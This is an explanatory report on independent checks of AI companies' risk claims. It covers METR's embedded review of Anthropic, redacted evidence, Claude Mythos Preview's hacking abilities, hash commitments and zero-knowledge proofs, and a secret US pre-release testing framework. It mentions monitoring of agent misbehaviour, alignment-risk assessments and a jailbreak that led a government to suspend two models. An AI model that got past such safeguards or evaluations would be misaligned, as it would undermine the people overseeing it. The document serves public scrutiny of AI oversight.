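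SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving it more access and wider rights afterwards. An evaluator therefore needs Anthropic's approval to publish while it is trying to move up a level. Anthropic decides which evaluators advance, though one that starts with a harsh report may be more useful to the public than a polite one.

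Anthropic compared the arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners in the largest banks. Bank examiners work for a public authority with legal powers, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected to the scale, saying that large banks get whole teams and decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week and hoped it would become standard.

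### Ajeya Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Publication rights matter less if an evaluator uses them only to announce a verdict. In a personal essay published on 25 September, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should also publish as much as possible of the data behind their conclusions, a standard she calls "evidence transparency". Outsiders would still have to trust the evaluators not to lie, but would no longer have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions.

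Cotra argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that scientists have no settled way to measure the danger. An auditor who certifies a vague claim adds little. She would rather see evaluators investigate open questions, as scientists do, and produce new evidence. The February survey illustrates her point. Readers learn much less from "METR agrees that the risk is very low" than from the fact that the lowest answer covered everything below 50%.

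She expects three benefits. Companies would learn one another's safety methods in enough detail to copy them, which they can't easily do in private because sharing secrets with competitors is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than company staff from moving fast, could help set standards. Everyone could also judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to hire a lenient one.

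Cotra accepts that evaluators will sometimes fall short of this. In the Hugging Face investigation, she and her colleagues described their method in an appendix but did not release their prompts or code, so outsiders can't reproduce the analysis. She thinks a careful reader of the report can still interpret the findings about as well as she can.

### The reply from trade secrets and leaks

Companies reply that the evidence is often commercially valuable. A person who had dealt with the AI companies told Reuters that the information evaluators need to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions. A company that expects its secrets to be published will show evaluators less, and the public report may then be well documented but leave out what matters.

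Confidential files may also leak from the evaluator itself. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for the information it holds, and it keeps information at the strictest level siloed even from other METR staff. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public AI models, and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. The incidents show that outsiders target evaluators, who may hold secrets from several rival companies at once.

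The risk of theft is a reason for METR to have strong security and for some files to stay on Anthropic's premises. It doesn't justify letting Anthropic veto METR's conclusions, because files can be stolen whether or not METR publishes anything, and a statement such as "we disagree with this claim" reveals no technology.

### The redactions of November 2026

A METR report on Anthropic was a hard test of Cotra's standard six weeks after her essay. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

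According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models nearly twice as fast as before, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main measurement, that scores on Anthropic's version of a public benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

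METR again had the opinions of Anthropic's staff, who estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these estimates very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. In February, Anthropic had not had much better evidence than staff opinions, but this time METR did, including results from models that the company had not released.

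The public saw little of that evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions and disclose that redactions had been made, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they hid. The evidence was also open to several interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Other scientists might have been most useful in interpreting it, but they couldn't see the data. Infobae reports that METR admitted it had not achieved evidence transparency and that the public had to trust its judgement more than was ideal.

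Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger that METR was worried about.

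His argument is strong where evidence of a danger would also show others how to create it. Cotra wants rivals to copy one another's safety methods from public reports, and they could copy a way of accelerating research as easily. The argument doesn't apply to most evidence about safeguards, such as how often a monitoring system misses an agent's misbehaviour, although attackers might want that information. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and McCandlish gave both a commercial reason and a safety reason for the same cuts, so readers can't tell how many the company would have made for safety alone.

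It is unclear whether the embedded METR staff will run into the same problem. McCandlish said that the November assessment began well before the embedding arrangement and was separate from it. According to UA.News, the new terms permit redactions of customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, a much narrower set than "any non-public information". It is not obvious that a discovery about how to train models faster counts as architecture, so the first serious disagreement may be about what that category covers.

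The November work did lead METR to disagree publicly with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out the same day as the August report it covers. METR had read a private version of that report and extensive other internal data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In May, METR had accepted Anthropic's conclusion but criticised the evidence. With better access, it questioned one of the company's conclusions, but readers could see less of the basis for its view.

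### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who examines them. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up in exchange for their privileged access. An evaluator that embarrasses a company may not get to test its next model.

METR has gone further than most to limit this dependence. It says that it is funded by donations, has never accepted money from AI companies and does not take donations from employees of the leading ones. In August 2026 it announced around $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. But it uses a lot of free computing from the companies whose models it tests. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this and its access to unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". It promises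 to disclose any conflicts of interest it can't remove.

Faculty, the AI business that Anthropic announced as its first embedded evaluator, has a more ordinary commercial conflict. Its owner, the consulting firm Accenture, also works with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. NPR found no mention of this possible conflict in the two companies' press releases. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Anthropic said in September that it was still working out what Faculty would see and how it would report its findings.

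Companies also decide how much time evaluators get. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test the Astra model before release, and that it received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio had already cut the scope of its work to fit the schedule. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power", and that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

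Working inside the company creates social pressures too. Chiodo told Krywko that embedded auditors get a desk and a badge, go to staff drinks on Fridays and become friends with the people they are supposed to criticise. Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, and that access is hard to get from a distance. Auditors could rotate, as bank examiners do, but each newcomer would have to learn how the company works, and METR has only six people there.

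Someone other than a company's management could choose the reviewer. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors, can request an outside review of a risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August report and wrote that, in its place, he would at least request one next time.

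## Claude Mythos Preview: claims about a model the public could not use

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the stronger model that METR's May review did not cover, and declined to release it to the public. Anthropic said the model was so good at finding software flaws and writing exploits (code that uses a flaw to break into or crash a system) that defenders needed a head start. Most outsiders therefore could not test the model. They also could not see most of the flaws it had found, because attackers could use any that nobody had repaired.

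### The claims and who could test them

On the day of the announcement, Anthropic staff published their evidence in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in about a month and could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Engineers with no security training had asked for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning. In a test on known flaws in Firefox, the model wrote 181 working exploits, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 wrote two in several hundred attempts.

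Anthropic gave the model to a group called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to search their own programs and open-source software for security flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for model use, donated $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

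More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic described most of them without naming the software. It reported flaws privately to maintainers, the people who look after a program, much as the Paraphrase Project had warned the makers of DNA-screening software before publishing. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and Anthropic hired security contractors to check the reports first so that they would not have to sort through false alarms.

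The contractors had checked 198 reports by April. Their severity rating matched the model's in 89% of cases and was within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues calculated that if this agreement held for the rest, Anthropic had more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands of high severity. But Anthropic sent the flaws that looked most severe for checking first, so the 198 were not a random sample.

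### What outside testers could add

The UK's AI Security Institute was able to test the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, the model had to break into small practice systems and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. It succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

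The second was a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker needs 32 steps to take it over completely, which UK AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in three of its ten attempts, and no earlier model had finished. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

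The model failed to complete a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. UK AISI also pointed out that its networks had no defenders watching them and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that UK AISI tested a newer version of the model in May, and that it finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. These tests are good evidence that Mythos Preview attacked networks better than its predecessors. They are much weaker evidence for Anthropic's most striking claim, that the model found thousands of unknown flaws in real software, because UK AISI ran the attacks on practice networks it knew to be vulnerable.

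The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute in London, also analysed the model. Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking* reports that CETaS director Alexander Babuta told the centre's annual conference that Mythos Preview showed major improvements in cybersecurity and could exploit unknown flaws in real systems, but that he was optimistic about the outlook. His remarks were expert judgement and included no new measurements.

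Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), released on the day of the announcement, covered a different danger, that the model might do harm on its own initiative. Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and wrote that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. The public version omits passages that might help someone misuse the model and passages Anthropic considered too commercially sensitive. An internal Stress-Testing Team could read the full text, but even that would not have shown how many software flaws were real.

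Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, use the release as an example of missing evidence. They acknowledge that UK AISI and CETaS had evaluated the model independently. But the risk report still had redactions, many capability tests relied on Anthropic's own methods, and outsiders could not reproduce the safety claims. They add that these gaps remained under the most cooperative disclosure arrangements anyone can currently observe.

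### Hash commitments

Anthropic tried to make up for some of this secrecy by publishing hashes of documents it was not ready to release. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string. Anthropic used a version of SHA-3, a standard hash function, that produces 56 characters.

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in April and writes a report on it. She can make a hash commitment by running the report through the hash function and publishing only the resulting 56 characters. In August, once the maintainers have repaired the flaw, she publishes the report. Anyone can then run it through the same function and compare the result with the string from April. If the two match, she had the report in April and has not altered it since.

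The method depends on two properties of the function. Nobody can feasibly work out the report from the string, although an attacker could recover a very short text by testing guesses. The researcher also cannot feasibly prepare two different reports with the same string and choose between them later. For the version that Anthropic used, the best general method would need about 2^112 attempts (a 34-digit number) to find such a pair.

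The commitment doesn't show whether the report is true. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the files "could be empty". A matching string doesn't show that a flaw is serious, or even that it exists. The strings also don't support the number of flaws that Anthropic claimed. The post listed 15 strings, while Anthropic claimed thousands of flaws, and some strings belonged to the same finding because Anthropic hashed a report and its exploit separately.

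The same limit would apply to the chatbot filter in the first section. If the company had published a hash of its 1,000 prompts before running the test, an outsider who later received the prompts could confirm that nobody had swapped difficult prompts for easier ones, but would still have to read them to find out whether 600 were rewordings of a single question.

A dishonest company could also publish hashes of hundreds of reports and later release only the reports that turned out well. Anthropic's later rules partly guard against this. It now keeps a public ledger of hashes, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. According to *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic never removes a hash and marks abandoned findings as withdrawn. Each hash covers a file that describes the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings known at the time, so a skilled reader can eventually test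 the flaw as well as the hash.

The dates are less reliable than the hashes. The "date committed" beside each entry comes from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or first listed the hash. To know when a hash became public, a reader needs a saved copy of the ledger. The ledger also uses a longer version of SHA-3 than the April post did, so matching a file to a ledger entry does not verify any of the 15 original commitments. Anthropic promised to release the documents behind those commitments within 135 days of reporting each flaw. In July the post still showed only their hashes, though the limit had not yet passed for flaws reported in April.

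### Zero-knowledge proofs and Google's quantum circuits

A zero-knowledge proof can convince readers at once that a statement is true without showing them why, whereas with a hash commitment they have to wait for the document. Suppose a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and a friend says that they differ in colour. The man hides them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they were, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the friend would have to guess, and would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million tries (1 in 2^20). After 20 correct answers the man can be nearly certain that the balls differ, but he doesn't know which is red.

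Google used a zero-knowledge proof for a security disclosure in March 2026. Cryptocurrencies and other systems rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could break. Google's researchers had designed a more efficient quantum circuit, the sequence of operations that such a computer would run. They estimated that the circuit needed only about 1,200 logical qubits (the error-corrected units in which a quantum computer stores information) and that early machines could break a key in as little as nine minutes.

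Publishing the circuit could have helped a future attacker. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that the team instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which let others verify the estimate without learning the sensitive details. Roughly, Google ran the secret circuit through a program that tests whether a circuit works and counts the resources it uses, then published a mathematical certificate showing that the program had run and what its result was. Anyone could check the certificate on an ordinary computer.

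Two weeks later the security company Trail of Bits published a certificate for a circuit that appeared to beat Google's on every measure. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that its staff had produced the certificate by exploiting several bugs in Google's checking program, not by making a discovery in quantum computing. Google repaired the program, and its scientific claims stood. But a reader who trusted the certificate alone would have wrongly believed that a better circuit existed. Trail of Bits could find the bugs because the program was public, even though Google's circuit was secret.

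A proof also covers only the exact statement it proves. Google's proof was about a circuit, but the nine-minute estimate also depends on assumptions about the speed and error rate of machines that nobody has built. Symbolic Software (2026) examined the proof's scope and still called it a reasonable use of the technique, in principle, for a problem with no good precedent.

Craig Gidney, one of the researchers, described the proof as a compromise and wrote that the team had not expected the circuits to stay secret through the year. He complained that keeping one secret means keeping another. By 2 June, other researchers had reproduced and improved the withheld circuits, according to *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). Their work was better evidence for Google's claim than the certificate, but it also ended whatever protection the secrecy had given.

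Anthropic could in principle have used a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had an input that crashes a particular program, since a computer can check whether a program crashes. But it would have had to name the program, which would have told attackers where to look. A computer can't check in this way whether a flaw is "critical", which depends on who uses the software and for what, or whether a model is too dangerous to release.

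### The sceptics and the replies

Within a week, the security blogger flyingpenguin criticized the announcement in *The Boy That Cried Mythos*. The post objects that Anthropic's three main documents cited one another, that the most technical of them gave no count of the flaws, and that no partner had confirmed any specific finding. It also says the claim of "thousands" of severe flaws rested on 198 human reviews.

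His strongest point concerns the 181 Firefox exploits, which came from 250 attempts, a success rate of 72.4%. Almost all of them relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two from the test, the rate fell to 4.4%, or 11 in 250. Anthropic had disclosed this in its system card, but not beside the headline number. It had also run the test without some of the browser's normal defences, as Carlini and colleagues say in a footnote. The result shows that Mythos Preview could reliably exploit two flaws that Opus 4.6 had mostly failed to exploit, not that it could exploit 72% of the flaws it was given.

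The blogger also cited AISLE, a start-up that sells AI security tools. AISLE tested eight small, cheap, freely available models on one of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, which was in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight detected it. But AISLE had pointed the models towards the flaw, which made the task much easier than searching hundreds of files for it. The blogger himself dismissed one of Anthropic's benchmarks as an "open-book exam" for the same reason.

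AISLE is more careful than some who quote it, and says it did not match Mythos Preview at writing exploits on its own. Its better evidence is that, around the same time, it found several other flaws in FreeBSD that outsiders validated and Anthropic had not reported. This suggests that Mythos Preview was not the only way to find such flaws, though it doesn't show how the two would compare on the same search.

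Schneier (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, drew partly on AISLE's work and wrote in April that it was unclear how much of an advance the new models were. In June he wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that it was "just not true" that Mythos Preview found flaws better than other models. He thought something was fishy about the data because almost none of the dangerous flaws had been patched, and he objected that Anthropic asked people to trust it instead of releasing details. One reader replied that without those details Schneier could not know that the claim was false either.

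### What the patches have shown

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, well within the promised 90 days. Its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) partly addresses the complaint about partners. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of high or critical severity. Together, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical.

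Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Many maintainers were still within the usual 90 days, some had probably repaired flaws without announcing it, and others were overwhelmed. Several had asked Anthropic to slow down. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to an open-source security mailing list, relayed the totals from the public page where Anthropic tracks its reports. Anthropic (2026) updated that page on 2 November.

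| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

The 90-day window explains less of the gap in November than it did in May. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no known patch five months later. Some may have been duplicates, which Anthropic removed from its totals in November, and others may have patches that it missed. But overworked maintainers probably explain much of the gap, and a flaw can be real even if it goes unpatched for months.

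The evidence is fairly strong that most of the flaws are real. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% as valid. Anthropic pays these firms, and counts a finding as valid even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. The firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the 37,966 candidates. Anthropic had reported 3,225 flaws to maintainers without this independent check, some at the maintainers' request.

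The severity ratings were less reliable. In May, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were high or critical. In November Anthropic published a grid comparing the model's ratings with the firms' for 1,868 findings in its ledger, and reported 88% exact agreement, about the same as in April. Agreement was much lower for the 302 flaws that the model rated critical. The firms agreed on 170 of them (56%) and downgraded most of the others to high. In all, the firms rated 189 flaws in the grid critical, so reviewers have yet to confirm April's estimate of more than a thousand.

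Anthropic's claim of "thousands of high- and critical-severity flaws" now looks plausible, because the firms had rated 1,411 flaws high or critical and most candidates were still waiting for review. But the public totals cover only open-source software, so they don't show whether Anthropic's claims about closed systems such as Microsoft's Windows are true. The makers of those systems would have to confirm the flaws themselves.

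It is harder to establish how much of this work needed Mythos Preview. Anthropic's totals combine findings from several Claude models. FreeBSD's maintainers released patches that credited Nicholas Carlini "using Claude", but the FreeBSD developer cracauer, in the post *Two more FreeBSD security fixes out of Anthropic Claude*, was unsure whether this meant Mythos Preview or a public model. The patches confirm that the flaws existed, but they don't show whether public models could have found them.

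Benchmarks bear more directly on that comparison. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents results from outside benchmarks for writing exploits. Mythos Preview did best on two new academic ones, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, although Anthropic had supported the development of both. Together with UK AISI's tests, these results make Schneier's flat denial hard to defend if it covers writing exploits as well as finding flaws.

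Anthropic also predicted that other companies would soon have similar models. By the time The Decoder published *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was close enough to Mythos Preview for outsiders to compare the two. The article reports that both models substantially exceeded the trend UK AISI had estimated in February, in which AI's cyberattack abilities doubled every 4.7 months. UK AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

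### Whether Anthropic should have decided alone

Some independent observers supported the restriction, including the software developer Simon Willison in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). The slow patching since then supports his view, because a public release in April would have given attackers the same tool while nearly all the flaws were still open.

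In April, Schneier objected that one company was deciding which critical systems got protection first. He wrote that Anthropic has limited staff and expertise, and that the people who suffer when it misses something never had a say. Hatheway (2026) similarly complained in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that the public was relying on the discretion of a few executives. She did not think a review by intelligence agencies and industry would be much better, and proposed a network of independent institutes with their own funding and computers.

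Governments acted before most of the evidence was public. The British government sent businesses an open letter about the threat (Assured, 2026), and the United States followed in June with an executive order and export controls on Anthropic's models. British officials, at least, could draw on UK AISI's own tests as well as Anthropic's claims.

Anthropic has since given more people access. In August it made a successor, Claude Mythos 5, available through its security product and announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models. Anthropic decides who qualifies, so a sceptic who wants to test these models without the usual restrictions still needs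 the company's approval.

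## The US government's unpublished framework for testing AI models

Anthropic chooses who may use its strongest models without the usual restrictions, but since June 2026 the US government has also had a say. Developers can give officials an unreleased model to test, and the officials help decide which customers get early access. This resembles the confidential reviews in the earlier cases, except that the rules of the review are also secret. The White House has not published any of its seven pages of rules. METR, by contrast, could tell readers which of Anthropic's claims it had checked and on what terms.

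### How the public test reports stopped

Until that summer, CAISI was the main government body that tested AI models before release, and it published some of what it found. On 5 May 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI, announced agreements to test new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could see what the models could do without them.

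Within a week the Commerce Department had taken the announcement off its website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the link led first to an error message and later to CAISI's site, and that the reason was unclear. A Wall Street Journal article, also published in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, later reported that White House officials had told CAISI to remove the announcement while they finished an executive order.

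President Trump signed that order on 2 June, two months after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for public release. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several departments to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework within 60 days. The benchmark tests how well a model can attack computer systems, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, uses the results to decide whether the model is a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give officials access for up to 30 days and help them choose "trusted partners" who will receive the model early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public may wait longer than a month.

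Trump called off an earlier signing because he didn't want the government to slow down innovation, and the final order expressly creates no compulsory licence. The order requires only the benchmark to be classified.

About a week after the signing, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. The Journal's sources said CAISI was still testing models internally. OpenAI and other companies had argued for preserving CAISI's powers, and some officials complained that the order assigned work CAISI was already doing to a new group.

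The officials could stop the reports just by giving an instruction because CAISI had apparently never promised to publish them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

### The order that took two Claude models offline

On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over the government's secrecy. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.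 The government had never before used this export-control power to restrict access to an AI model.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern. Officials had told the company only verbally about a possible jailbreak, a technique for getting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic understood the technique to be asking Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix any flaws. After examining a report that it believed lay behind the order, the company concluded that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work.

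Anthropic was disputing a verdict without having seen all the evidence, which is the position outsiders are usually in, and everyone else knew even less. Anthropic had an interest in playing the technique down, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out that the government had not published the directive. Keeping the jailbreak secret made sense because other people could have used it. But if the flaws really were already known, publishing a list of them would have let outsiders give GPT-5.5 the same task and see whether Anthropic was right.

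The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Before that, Mythos 5 had returned only for organisations the government had designated as trusted partners. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. The government has not said who these partners were or how it chose them.

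### What outsiders know about the framework

On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework was complete but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The official added that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean that the White House would "broadcast them to everyone" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials briefed only the companies they had invited.

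People briefed on the meetings outlined the framework to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, the company limits its own employees' access, and a detailed log records who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration share the review. They encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they plan to release. This addresses a weakness of any pre-release test, which is that customers may get a different model from the one tested.

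The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download, though officials told companies that this might change, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). A test before release is the last chance to stop a dangerous open model, because nobody can withdraw it afterwards the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

This outline doesn't show what counts as a dangerous model, what officials do when they find one, or who the participants are. Neither the government nor a company has to publish a result or even disclose that a review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered in September that his company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive", which gives no information about the model.

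### The lawsuit over the missing text

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government in the United States, asked four federal offices for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. It also asked who was taking part and what legal authority the government relied on. The requests also covered GOLD EAGLE, a programme through which the government and companies coordinate the repair of software flaws. The White House had announced GOLD EAGLE on 14 July without naming any of the companies.

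The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which Cairncross runs, replied that it would need more than 20 days because it had few people to search for the records. On 1 September Protect Democracy sued and asked the court to order the records released by the end of the month.

Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) concedes that early orders of this kind are uncommon in FOIA cases. It cites several exceptions, including a 2006 case in which a court ordered the release of records on warrantless wiretapping in time for hearings in Congress. Protect Democracy argued that delay would make these records useless too, because new models appear every few weeks and each one is subject to rules that outsiders cannot examine. GOLD EAGLE also depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share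 information about cyber threats, and Congress had to decide soon whether to renew it.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. But on 30 October, ONCD refused to release anything, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. ONCD's letter included a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld document and the legal ground for withholding it, so the requester can challenge the decision. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a report on a website that follows AI lawsuits, goes through the list.

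| Withheld record | Date (2026) | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects classified information. ONCD wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". This appears to conflict with the White House official's description of the framework as unclassified in August. Someone may have classified the text since then, or the text may refer to the secret threshold for covered models. In the second case, ONCD could black out the threshold and release the rest. FOIA requires agencies to release any part they can reasonably separate, but ONCD says that nothing in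 the 60 pages can be separated.

Exemption 3 covers information that another law keeps confidential. The government relies on the same 2015 act that Protect Democracy wanted Congress to debate with access to the records. The act is a plausible reason to withhold what companies tell the government about cyber threats, but a less obvious reason to withhold the government's own procedures. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information. The government applies it to the 28 messages because the lists of partners came from companies' confidential customer lists.

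Exemption 5 covers, among other things, legal advice, presidential communications and discussion that precedes a decision. It suits a draft order that officials were discussing with government lawyers, but it suits the framework less well, because officials had announced that the framework was finished and had briefed companies on it. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that filed its own FOIA request, told Mitchell that final agency decisions like this one are "textbook public records". ONCD is part of the Executive Office of the President, so its claim to presidential confidentiality has some basis, but the order made the Treasury and two other departments responsible for designing the framework.

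In the index, the first message clearing trusted partners is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so officials were approving companies' early customers before they had finished writing the rules. The only record the government offers on its legal authority is a draft of the order from May. The government listed no record described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, although Protect Democracy had asked for them.

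As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions in the documents it reviewed. A judge in a FOIA case can read the withheld records in private and order the government to release them. Such a judge would be a confidential reviewer with a power that METR lacks, but would decide whether the law allows the secrecy rather than whether the tests are good.

### Which parts need to be secret

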